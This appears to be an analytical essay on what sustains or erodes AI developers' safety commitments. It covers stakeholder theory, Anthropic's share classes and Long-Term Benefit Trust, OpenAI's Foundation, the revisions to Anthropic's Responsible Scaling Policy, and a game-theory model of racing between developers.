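Connolly and his co-authors also noted that an organisation doesn't have to satisfy every group at once, and can concentrate on each one when it is about to make an important decision. A developer might therefore announce strong safeguards while legislators are drafting a bill, and talk mostly about growth in the weeks before a share sale.

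### Which groups managers notice

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997), by Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood, tries to explain which groups get managers' attention. Salience, the priority managers give to a group's claims, rises with how many of three attributes they think the group has: power to get its way, legitimacy (people regard its claim as proper), and urgency (its claim matters a great deal and can't wait). The examples in the table are invented.

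| Attributes | Type of stakeholder | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | A large shareholder that has never raised an objection |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | Academics who study the effects of chatbots on schools |
| Urgency | Demanding | A lone protester at the office door |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | A cloud company in the middle of a long contract |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Thieves threatening to publish stolen model weights |
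| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | Injured users who can't afford to sue |
| All three | Definitive | A regulator with a deadline for a safety report |

Groups can move between rows. A dependent group gains power when a stronger one takes up its cause. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, Alaskan residents gained power by relying on the state government and the courts.

Agle, Mitchell and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld tested the idea in *Who Matters to CEOs?* (1999) by surveying the chief executives of 80 large American companies. The executives gave higher priority to groups they rated as more powerful, legitimate and urgent. But the same people gave both sets of ratings, so the result is much better evidence about how executives think than about what their companies did.

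Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, applied the scheme to AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the data, models and computing behind AI products. They kept power and urgency but set legitimacy aside, arguing that these supply chains are new and society has few settled ways to decide whose claims on them are legitimate. This choice is reasonable for describing who gets results today, but it removes the attribute the affected public relies on most and ranks an injured user below an extortionist.

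### Withholding a resource and attaching conditions

Groups also differ in how they can press a company. Jeff Frooman, in *Stakeholder Influence Strategies* (1999), distinguished withholding a resource from continuing to supply it with conditions attached. A group can do either directly or through an ally. Which it chooses should depend on who needs whom:

| | The group can do without the company | The group needs the company |
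|---|---|---|
| **The company needs the group** | Withholds directly | Attaches conditions directly |
| **The company can do without the group** | Withholds through an ally | Attaches conditions through an ally |

A group's threat to withhold resources is credible only if the group could bear the resulting loss. A researcher with three job offers can threaten to resign. Amazon has too large a stake in Anthropic to threaten credibly to stop supplying chips, so Frooman's scheme suggests that it would keep supplying them and bargain over terms.

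Groups with nothing to withhold from a company need allies. Frooman's main case was Earth Island Institute, an environmental group that wanted the tuna company StarKist to stop buying fish caught by methods that killed dolphins. The group sold StarKist nothing and bought little from it, but it could encourage consumers to boycott the company. A campaigner for AI safety is in much the same position and could try to persuade large customers to demand a safeguard, or legislators to require one. Success would change the preference of a group that already has power, but would hardly change the campaigner's own power.

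### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a developer has promised to halt training whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and a new model has made that promise expensive. Score each constituency's preference as +1 if it wants the developer to keep the promise, −1 if it wants the promise dropped, and 0 if it doesn't mind. Then multiply each preference, *p*, by a weight for that group's power, *w*, and add the results:

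*Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

All the figures here are made up.

| Constituency | Preference | Power weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Compute suppliers | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Customers | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Staff | +1 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Regulators | +1 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **−0.30** |

The score is negative, so the promise should fail. With equal weights of 0.20, the score is zero. Adding the affected public at +1 and weighting all six groups equally raises the score to about +0.17, so the promise should survive. The original groups' positions are the same in all three calculations, so the conclusion depends entirely on the choice of weights, including the choice to leave the public out, which gives it a weight of zero.

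Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the score depends on how the analyst divides the constituencies. Amazon and Google are both investors and compute suppliers, so an analyst could merge those two constituencies into one. The equally weighted score would then be +0.25 across four constituencies, instead of zero across five. Staff who own shares are similarly hard to classify, because they are also investors.

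The arithmetic is more useful for working out whose support would make a difference. With the original power weights, winning over the customers completely would raise the score only to −0.10, while persuading investors to become neutral would raise it to zero. A campaigner who believed these weights would spend more time on investors than on customers.

A weighted sum can still misrepresent a coalition. An investor at −1 might object but stay, or might withhold money the company can't do without, a loss that no amount of staff enthusiasm can offset. A coalition holds together when each indispensable member gets enough to stay, and the sign of the score doesn't determine whether they do.

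### Why vague promises should last longer

The same example shows why a company under pressure from several sides would prefer loose wording. Suppose the developer replaces its promise to halt training with one to take "appropriate measures, which may include a pause". Investors and compute suppliers read this and think there is a 10% chance that the company would ever stop. Staff and regulators, reading the same sentence, think the chance is 80%. Multiplying each contribution by the reader's own estimate gives:

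*−0.03 − 0.025 + 0 + 0.12 + 0.08 = +0.145*

The score has gone from −0.30 to about +0.15, although every group has the same power and wants the same thing as before. The model therefore predicts that vague commitments will outlive precise ones, because each group can interpret them as promising what it hopes for. The effect depends on trust. If staff and regulators also came to think that the chance was only 10%, the score would be −0.03, and the company would have gained almost nothing from the new wording.

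A vague promise works best before a model reaches the threshold. After that, the company either pauses or continues, and one side discovers that it had misread the promise. So a vague promise may remain in writing for years and still not count as persistent.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a related way to satisfy incompatible demands. They argued that organisations adopt policies and departments partly because society expects respectable organisations to have them. These bring legitimacy, which brings resources, but following them strictly can interfere with the work. Organisations often respond by decoupling policy from practice. They state their goals vaguely, avoid close inspection and count activities instead of results. For example, a hospital may report how many patients it treated but say much less about how many it cured.

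There is decent evidence that large companies announce policies and then don't carry them out. James Westphal and Edward Zajac, in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), followed American companies that had announced plans to buy back their own shares, a policy investors liked. Many didn't carry out the plans, and this was more common where top executives had more power over the board. Shareholders could in principle have checked whether the buybacks happened, whereas outsiders can't check whether an AI developer has kept a pledge of compute.

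An organisation's public account can differ from its internal practice without being a lie. In *Organizational Effectiveness* (not the 1980 article with the same main title), Gaertner and Ramnarayan defined an effective organisation as one that can give accounts of itself that its constituencies accept. They studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that paid for sewage treatment plants. The programme reported a 12% rise in productivity under a revised formula, when the old one would have shown a fall of about 30%. Gaertner and Ramnarayan thought that the formula should reflect a real change in the programme's work, but they also noted that the agency wanted to present the heavily criticised programme as favourably as possible. The figure went to outside bodies and had little influence on how the staff behaved. A developer could similarly publish honest counts of its safety tests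 without those counts affecting whether it releases a model.

Decoupling becomes harder when a promise is easy to check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers say publicly who can stop a system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An answer would count only if it included a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a stopping power that the company has used or tested under independent observation (or an admission that it has done neither). Such an answer leaves investors and staff much less room to interpret it differently.

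But their proposal also shows a limit to the prediction about vagueness. They designed the first step, publishing who holds which powers, so that a company wouldn't have to slow down or disclose what its models can do. Investors would lose little if the company kept such a promise, so the promise could last even though it is precise. Vagueness should help a commitment survive mainly when important groups disagree about what it promises.

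### Why the model suits AI developers

A frontier developer needs all its main constituencies at the same time. Some can replace the company more easily than it can replace them, and which ones have this advantage changes from month to month. After Anthropic's share sale, new investors were easier to find than spare computing capacity. An analyst who looks at one constituency at a time could easily miss an agreement among the others.

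Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023 illustrates this. The staff revolt and Microsoft's job offer would each have been weaker alone, because the employees needed somewhere to go and the offer meant little unless they were willing to accept it. But if most of Kahn's sources are right about the chip shortage that followed, this coalition didn't protect safety work.

A newer promise looks like one a broad coalition could accept. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Altman did the same for OpenAI. Staff and officials gain independent witnesses inside the company. Investors and cloud companies give up little, because outside evaluators at most developers can ask questions, warn or publish but can't stop a release. This fits the coalition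 model well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that access was a sensible place to start. At the end of 2026 the commitment was only months old, and nobody had yet seen it tested by an evaluator who wanted to delay a profitable launch.

### Does it explain change?

Critics of the model can fairly say that it describes who supports an organisation without explaining why that support changes. For example, the sewage programme accounted for more than 70% of the Environmental Protection Agency's funding until the 1982 budget slashed its funding, yet Gaertner and Ramnarayan found little reason to think that its operations had changed much. A constituency theorist can correctly say that Congress and the administration stopped accepting the programme's account of itself, but this only restates what happened. The cause lies in whatever changed the politicians' priorities, and the model doesn't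 explain that.

Connolly and his co-authors left much of this as a research question, asking how groups form and how they discover that they can change what an organisation does. Resource dependence theory gives a partial answer, because a group's power should change when the company finds a new supplier or loses an old one. Without such a rule, an analyst can make the model fit any outcome by choosing each group's weight after the event. For example, the analyst could conclude that investors had the most power if a developer abandons its promise to pause, or that staff did if it keeps the promise.

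The remedy is to write down the groups, their preferences and their weights before a promise comes under strain. The weights could be based on things outsiders can observe, such as shares of revenue or legal powers. Gaertner and Ramnarayan recommended following particular decisions through an organisation and repeatedly interviewing the officials who handled them. That would provide better evidence, but it requires access that AI developers rarely give.

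The prediction about wording is easier to test, because developers publish successive versions of their safety frameworks. Researchers could sort the clauses of an early version into precise and vague ones and see which survive revision. They would need to compare clauses that are about equally burdensome to keep. Promises to pause tend to be among the most burdensome in any framework, and a company might drop a precise one for that reason rather than for its precision.

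## The view that founders and mission trustees decide

Amazon owns about a seventh of Anthropic and generally can't vote its shares. A company can separate ownership from control rights, which are the legal powers to elect or remove directors and to approve or block decisions. It can give those rights to people who invested almost no money. If control rights are what matter, a safety commitment lasts as long as the people who hold them want it to. The founders hold them at Meta and SpaceX, and a nonprofit holds them at OpenAI. Anthropic divides them between its founders and a trust.

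### What control rights change

An investor who dislikes a costly safety promise can vote for directors who will drop it, or refuse to supply more money. In an ordinary listed company the vote is the bigger threat, because a majority of shareholders can replace the board even when the company has plenty of cash, and a hostile bidder can buy that majority. If founders or trustees hold the decisive votes, investors can only withhold money. That threat is weaker once the shares are trading, because a shareholder who sells passes the shares to another investor and the company's bank balance stays the same. A falling share price makes new capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of staff who own shares, but it doesn't give investors the votes to replace directors.

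The public benefit form also gives directors legal protection when they put the mission ahead of some profit. Anthropic warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026). Investors still wanted far more shares than it was selling. This weakens the argument that only developers that act to maximise profit can raise money, though many buyers may have taken the warning for boilerplate.

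However, control rights don't provide chips or staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Altman, but took him back within five days. The people in control can therefore make only decisions that leave them with a working company. Anthropic's cash gives it more such options than most developers have.

If this view is right, commitments should change when the people in control change their minds or are replaced. The timing of funding rounds and contract renewals should matter much less.

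### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report. The table is based on descriptions of the prospectus in NDTV Profit and in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* (2026). "General matters" are most of the questions shareholders vote on, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

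| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with few other votes | No |
| F | The founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
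| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of questions | No |

Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute it. Founder LLC holds the share, and each of the seven founders has one vote inside the LLC, so any four of them can direct the full 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) pointed out. Dario Amodei owns about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* (2026), and the other six have almost identical holdings. Together the founders own only roughly a seventh of Anthropic, about as much as Amazon does.

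The founders' ordinary shares add to that majority. Financial Express reported that each founder's Class A shares would carry 1.6% of total votes after the listing, or 11.2% for all seven. Adding the Class F share would bring the total to 61.3%.

A 450-day transition out of founder control begins if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. At the end of it, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Four founders could leave without triggering this, and any two of the remaining three would then direct a majority of the votes. Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. Staggered terms like these slow attempts to replace a board.

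### What the Trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission even when financial incentives conflict with it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a design with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a purpose trust, meaning that the trustees serve a stated aim and not particular beneficiaries. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask Anthropic for information, which it may withhold for some reasons, such as customer confidentiality.

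The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Notice alone doesn't stop an action, but it gives the trustees time to respond through the directors they elect.

Just before the listing, even that route was weaker than it looked. By loops' count, the board had seven seats in early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four, common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one director. But one of the Trust's seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat, and it is odd that they had left it empty for about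 five months.

The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap so in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023), and NDTV Profit reads the prospectus the same way. The trustees would have to replace directors who wouldn't act with others who would, and leave the decision to the new majority.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought one could. Hadfield seems closer to the truth, because a majority of directors can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, and the Trust chooses a majority of Anthropic's. The Trust would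 have to act through those directors, but that mostly just gives the founders more time.

The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's power was intended partly as a check on management, but it allowed a manager to help pick candidates for the board. The trustees still elect their own directors.

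### Who could overrule the Trust

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the website AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, had already written that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the majority needed would grow over time. They called this power a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees.

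Outsiders then looked for the exact rule for changing the Trust's rights. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found a voting threshold in the company's Delaware filings, though its author remained concerned. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives an early threshold of 75%, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. Separate majorities of founders' and preferred shares offered an alternative route. The wiki entry is fairly weak evidence, since an AI model checked it and confirmed it only in part. The threshold reported for later years is 85%.

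According to loops, the charter in force in October 2026 had no override. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public at the time.

Suppose an 85% threshold survived the listing. Its effect would depend on whether the Class F share counts towards it:

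| Votes that count | Founders' share | Everyone else's share | Support the founders would need from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | 61.3% | 38.7% | 61% |
| Class A only | 22.4% | 77.6% | 81% |

The last column is the votes the founders still need divided by the votes other shareholders hold. In the first row, they need another 23.7 percentage points out of the 38.7 that others hold. In both rows, neither the founders alone nor all the outside shareholders together have enough votes to end the Trust.

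The founders' power to block decisions is much more secure if Class F counts, because any four of them can then keep the other side from exceeding 49.9%. If it doesn't, at least five must vote against a decision to block it, since each has about 3.2% of the Class A votes and blocking an 85% majority takes more than 15%. Their combined share of those votes could also fall from 22.4% to about 16% if Amazon and Google sold their whole stakes, because Class N shares generally become Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. The founders have also promised 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If the votes transferred with the shares, the founders would be left with less than 5%. But they may keep control of the votes, because Dario Amodei already has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares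 held by donor-advised funds.

The rule may not be a simple 85% threshold, though. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He describes the employees' Class E votes as almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E would need about 1.6 times as many votes as Classes A and F combined to bring the founders from 61.3% to 85% without any Class A support. Employees also own Class A shares, which would reduce that number, but it is still large enough to suggest that Anthropic changed the threshold or counts the votes in some other way.

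If Mowshowitz is right, people who worried about investors should have worried about the founders instead. Public shareholders can't remove the Trust, but the founders it is meant to check can bypass it with enough support from their staff. That support might be hard to win for a decision that staff considered dangerous, but it would be easier if the founders could present the trustees as outsiders about to wreck the company.

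The public has no comparable say. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, but they mention no such right for people who might be harmed by an unsafe model. Trustees who did too little would answer mainly to the people who profit from the company.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit used to control a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, gave investors ordinary equity without a cap, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The nonprofit was a Delaware charity based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could have sued to block the change. Each agreed not to oppose it on certain terms, which Delaware's Kathy Jennings set out in a statement of no objection and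 California's Rob Bonta in a memorandum of understanding.

Under those terms, only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the balancing that public benefit corporations normally do. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a company director. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

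After the restructuring, Microsoft held a slightly larger stake than the Foundation but could not appoint directors. It kept a strong position as a supplier, because OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's Trust, whose trustees can only choose directors and hope that they act. The Foundation's committee can stop a release without first replacing anyone. The Foundation's weak point is its ties to the company. When the restructuring took effect, every member of its board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. The Foundation's wealth is also largely its holding in OpenAI, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave it with less to give away, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no stake to protect.

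### Founders without a trust

Founders control Meta and SpaceX, and neither company has an independent body that elects directors to protect a mission. Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each. SpaceX's 2026 listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times, while Anthropic's plan spreads it across seven people. That difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Dario and Daniela Amodei need only two more votes to direct the Class F share, and some of the seven have known each other for more than a decade.

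Investors aren't always the group pressing for less safety. Shielding a founder from shareholders protects a safety promise only when the founder cares about it more than they do. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who had raised such issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could never win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed, because he held a majority of the votes. Harm to children on social networks is very different from the risks that safety frameworks cover, but the voting works the same way.

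Anthropic's defenders can reply that this is why it also has a trust. As long as the founders remain, they control most shareholder votes and the Trust controls most board seats, so either can obstruct the other. This should help protect a promise when they disagree about it, but public shareholders can't save it if both want to drop it.

### What trustees are known to have influenced

The clearest evidence of the trustees' influence is their choice of directors. By October 2026 they had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and, loops infers, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and these appointments fit that description. One could answer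 that people who have run large organisations are better placed to make a company obey its own rules and can hire technical advisers.

The Trust also has a formal role in changes to Anthropic's safety framework. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the original 2023 terms, which required the board to approve any change after consulting the Trust. If that rule still applied in February 2026, the trustees had a chance to object before Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Either they accepted the change or their objections didn't prevent it. They may have won private concessions that outsiders can't know about.

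The limited release of Claude Mythos is a more promising case, because Anthropic gave up sales. In April 2026 it offered the model to nearly 50 partners instead of the public, and later invited about 150 more organisations. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* (2026), Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a wide release had to wait for stronger safeguards. That explanation doesn't mention the trustees, and no public evidence shows that they caused the decision, which the founders could easily have made without them. The first partners included Amazon, Broadcom and Microsoft, so some of the suppliers best placed to complain still had access.

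Trustees, like suppliers, may have influence even when they don't use their power. Managers who know that the Trust can replace most of the board may drop a reckless plan before anyone outside hears of it. Better evidence of the Trust's influence would be a case in which the trustees stopped the founders from abandoning a costly promise, but no such case is publicly known. If Anthropic keeps a promise that everyone in control agrees with, that is only weak evidence of the Trust's influence, because founders who care about safety are more likely both to keep such promises and to set up a trust.

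### Who restrains the founders?

The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic has also made them very rich. At the offering price, a 2% stake was worth more than $20 billion. The charity pledge considerably weakens the financial motive, although a founder who plans to give the money away may still want more to give.

A greater danger than money may be that founders come to believe safety itself requires them to stay ahead. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic's founders thought the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. Someone who believes this can drop a promise to pause without feeling they have betrayed the mission, and the trustees may well agree, since their own purpose is to combine the mission with the pursuit of profit.

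Mowshowitz finds similar reasoning in the October filing. In his reading, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and bases its business plan on AI that helps build better AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. It also will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. No shareholder can force that position on founders who hold 50.1% of the votes. They appear to have adopted it because of what OpenAI, Google and others might do.

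## The view that competitors decide

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, but they cannot control what OpenAI or Google releases. On the view that competitors decide, a rival can end a safety commitment without making any demands, simply by continuing to build while the developer that made the promise waits. Customers then move to the rival's better model, and the cautious company loses income and perhaps its influence over how the technology develops. Its managers can foresee this, so they may weaken the promise before any investor or customer complains. Anthropic gave much the same reason when it rewrote its promise to pause in February 2026.

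### What Anthropic first promised

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. More dangerous models had higher levels and needed stricter safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build stronger models before the required safeguards were ready, it would pause training or delay release until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

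Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that the danger from other companies' models wouldn't make the same danger acceptable in its own. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024. The wording still appears in a footnote to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate. The main text still committed Anthropic to pause training and, in the worst case, to delete a model's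 weights, so the promise would have seemed much firmer than it was to a reader who skipped the footnotes.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including filters that block help with biological weapons, because it could no longer show that the risk was low. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

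### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the commitments Anthropic will keep whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. The commitments include its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It also moved the harder safeguards, such as security strong enough to resist most state-backed thieves, to the industry recommendations and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

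An appendix contains what remains of it. Two commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could squeeze two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
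- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers the most obvious kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model for that.

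In exchange, the company promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". If the company relies heavily in a report on the argument that rivals are already creating the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve that report. According to its list of revisions, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a duty to pause.

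OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

| Policy | Starting point | Effect of rivals' conduct | If the company can't tell what rivals are doing |
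|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Strict safeguards or a pause | Almost none | The strict safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Strict safeguards or a pause | May lower the safeguards | The strict safeguards stay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strict safeguards | May lower them, but not to the rival's level | The strict safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Existing safeguards | May require stricter ones | The stricter ones don't apply |

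The last column matters most in practice. OpenAI needs evidence about its rivals before it can relax its commitments, whereas Anthropic now needs such evidence before it has to do more. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack enough information to tell whether its commitments apply.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't yet happened. It therefore changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do, and nobody outside the company had to demand it.

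Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too in its announcement of the new version. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any company alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

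Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put even less weight on recent events. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to fix flaws in the original design. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would need protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without a pause, possibly of years, or something equally disruptive. He also doubted that pausing alone would persuade anyone, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous and people would mostly see a pause as a false alarm.

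Competition therefore explains only part of the decision. It determined how much each month of a pause would hurt Anthropic, but the length of the pause depended on how hard the technical problem was. If Anthropic had known how to secure its models in a few weeks, it could probably have kept the old promise even in a close race.

### The critics' reading

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at the research organisation GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking the old promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have given governments a credible warning. Neither will happen if Anthropic reports that the risk is high and defends the release anyway. They also think that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding,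 and that some of those people now have less reason to trust its new promises.

Even so, they prefer the new policy to the alternatives. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think an honest, weaker policy is better than one it wouldn't follow.

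Their strongest objection builds on Anthropic's own argument. If a company can't act safely alone, it should work much harder for rules that bind everyone, and they think Anthropic has done less than this argument requires. Anthropic could also have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Neither step would have given a competitor much of an advantage, so fear of competitors poorly explains why Anthropic didn't do more.

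### Restraint as a game

A simple game shows how two developers, A and B, could end up racing even if both would rather not. Each chooses either to restrain itself or to race. The payoffs below are invented, and A's are listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If they play once, A does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B doesn't race, and 2 instead of 1 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, though both would have preferred the 4 they would get if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

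Repeated play can change the result. Suppose that each developer restrains itself until the other races, and from then on always races. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. Continued restraint is worth 4 in every round. Racing is worth 5 now and 2 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good when:

*4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)*

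Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so:

*δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3*

The numerator is the immediate gain from racing, and the denominator is how far the racer's payoff falls once the other side retaliates. A company that expects to compete for decades can easily meet a threshold of one third. But δ also includes the chance that there will be a next round. A perfectly patient developer that sees an 80% chance of this round settling the contest has a δ of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so it races.

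### Why poor visibility breaks it

The calculation assumes that each developer sees at once what the other has done. If B needs *k* rounds to find out that A is racing, A collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3. With a delay of two rounds, δ must be at least 0.58, and with four rounds it must be at least 0.76. If B never finds out, no value of δ is high enough. The agreement can also break down by mistake, because a developer that wrongly suspects its rival of racing will start racing itself.

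AI developers can see each other's products, but not each other's training runs, internal use of unreleased models or the amount of computing devoted to safety. A late launch might reflect caution or an engineering problem. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, an interviewer asked Altman whether Anthropic's approach was safe. "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he replied, as TheWrap reported. He called racing in this "fog of war" a bad thing. Altman had a commercial reason to raise doubts about a competitor that day, but his answer agrees with what Anthropic had written in its appendix.

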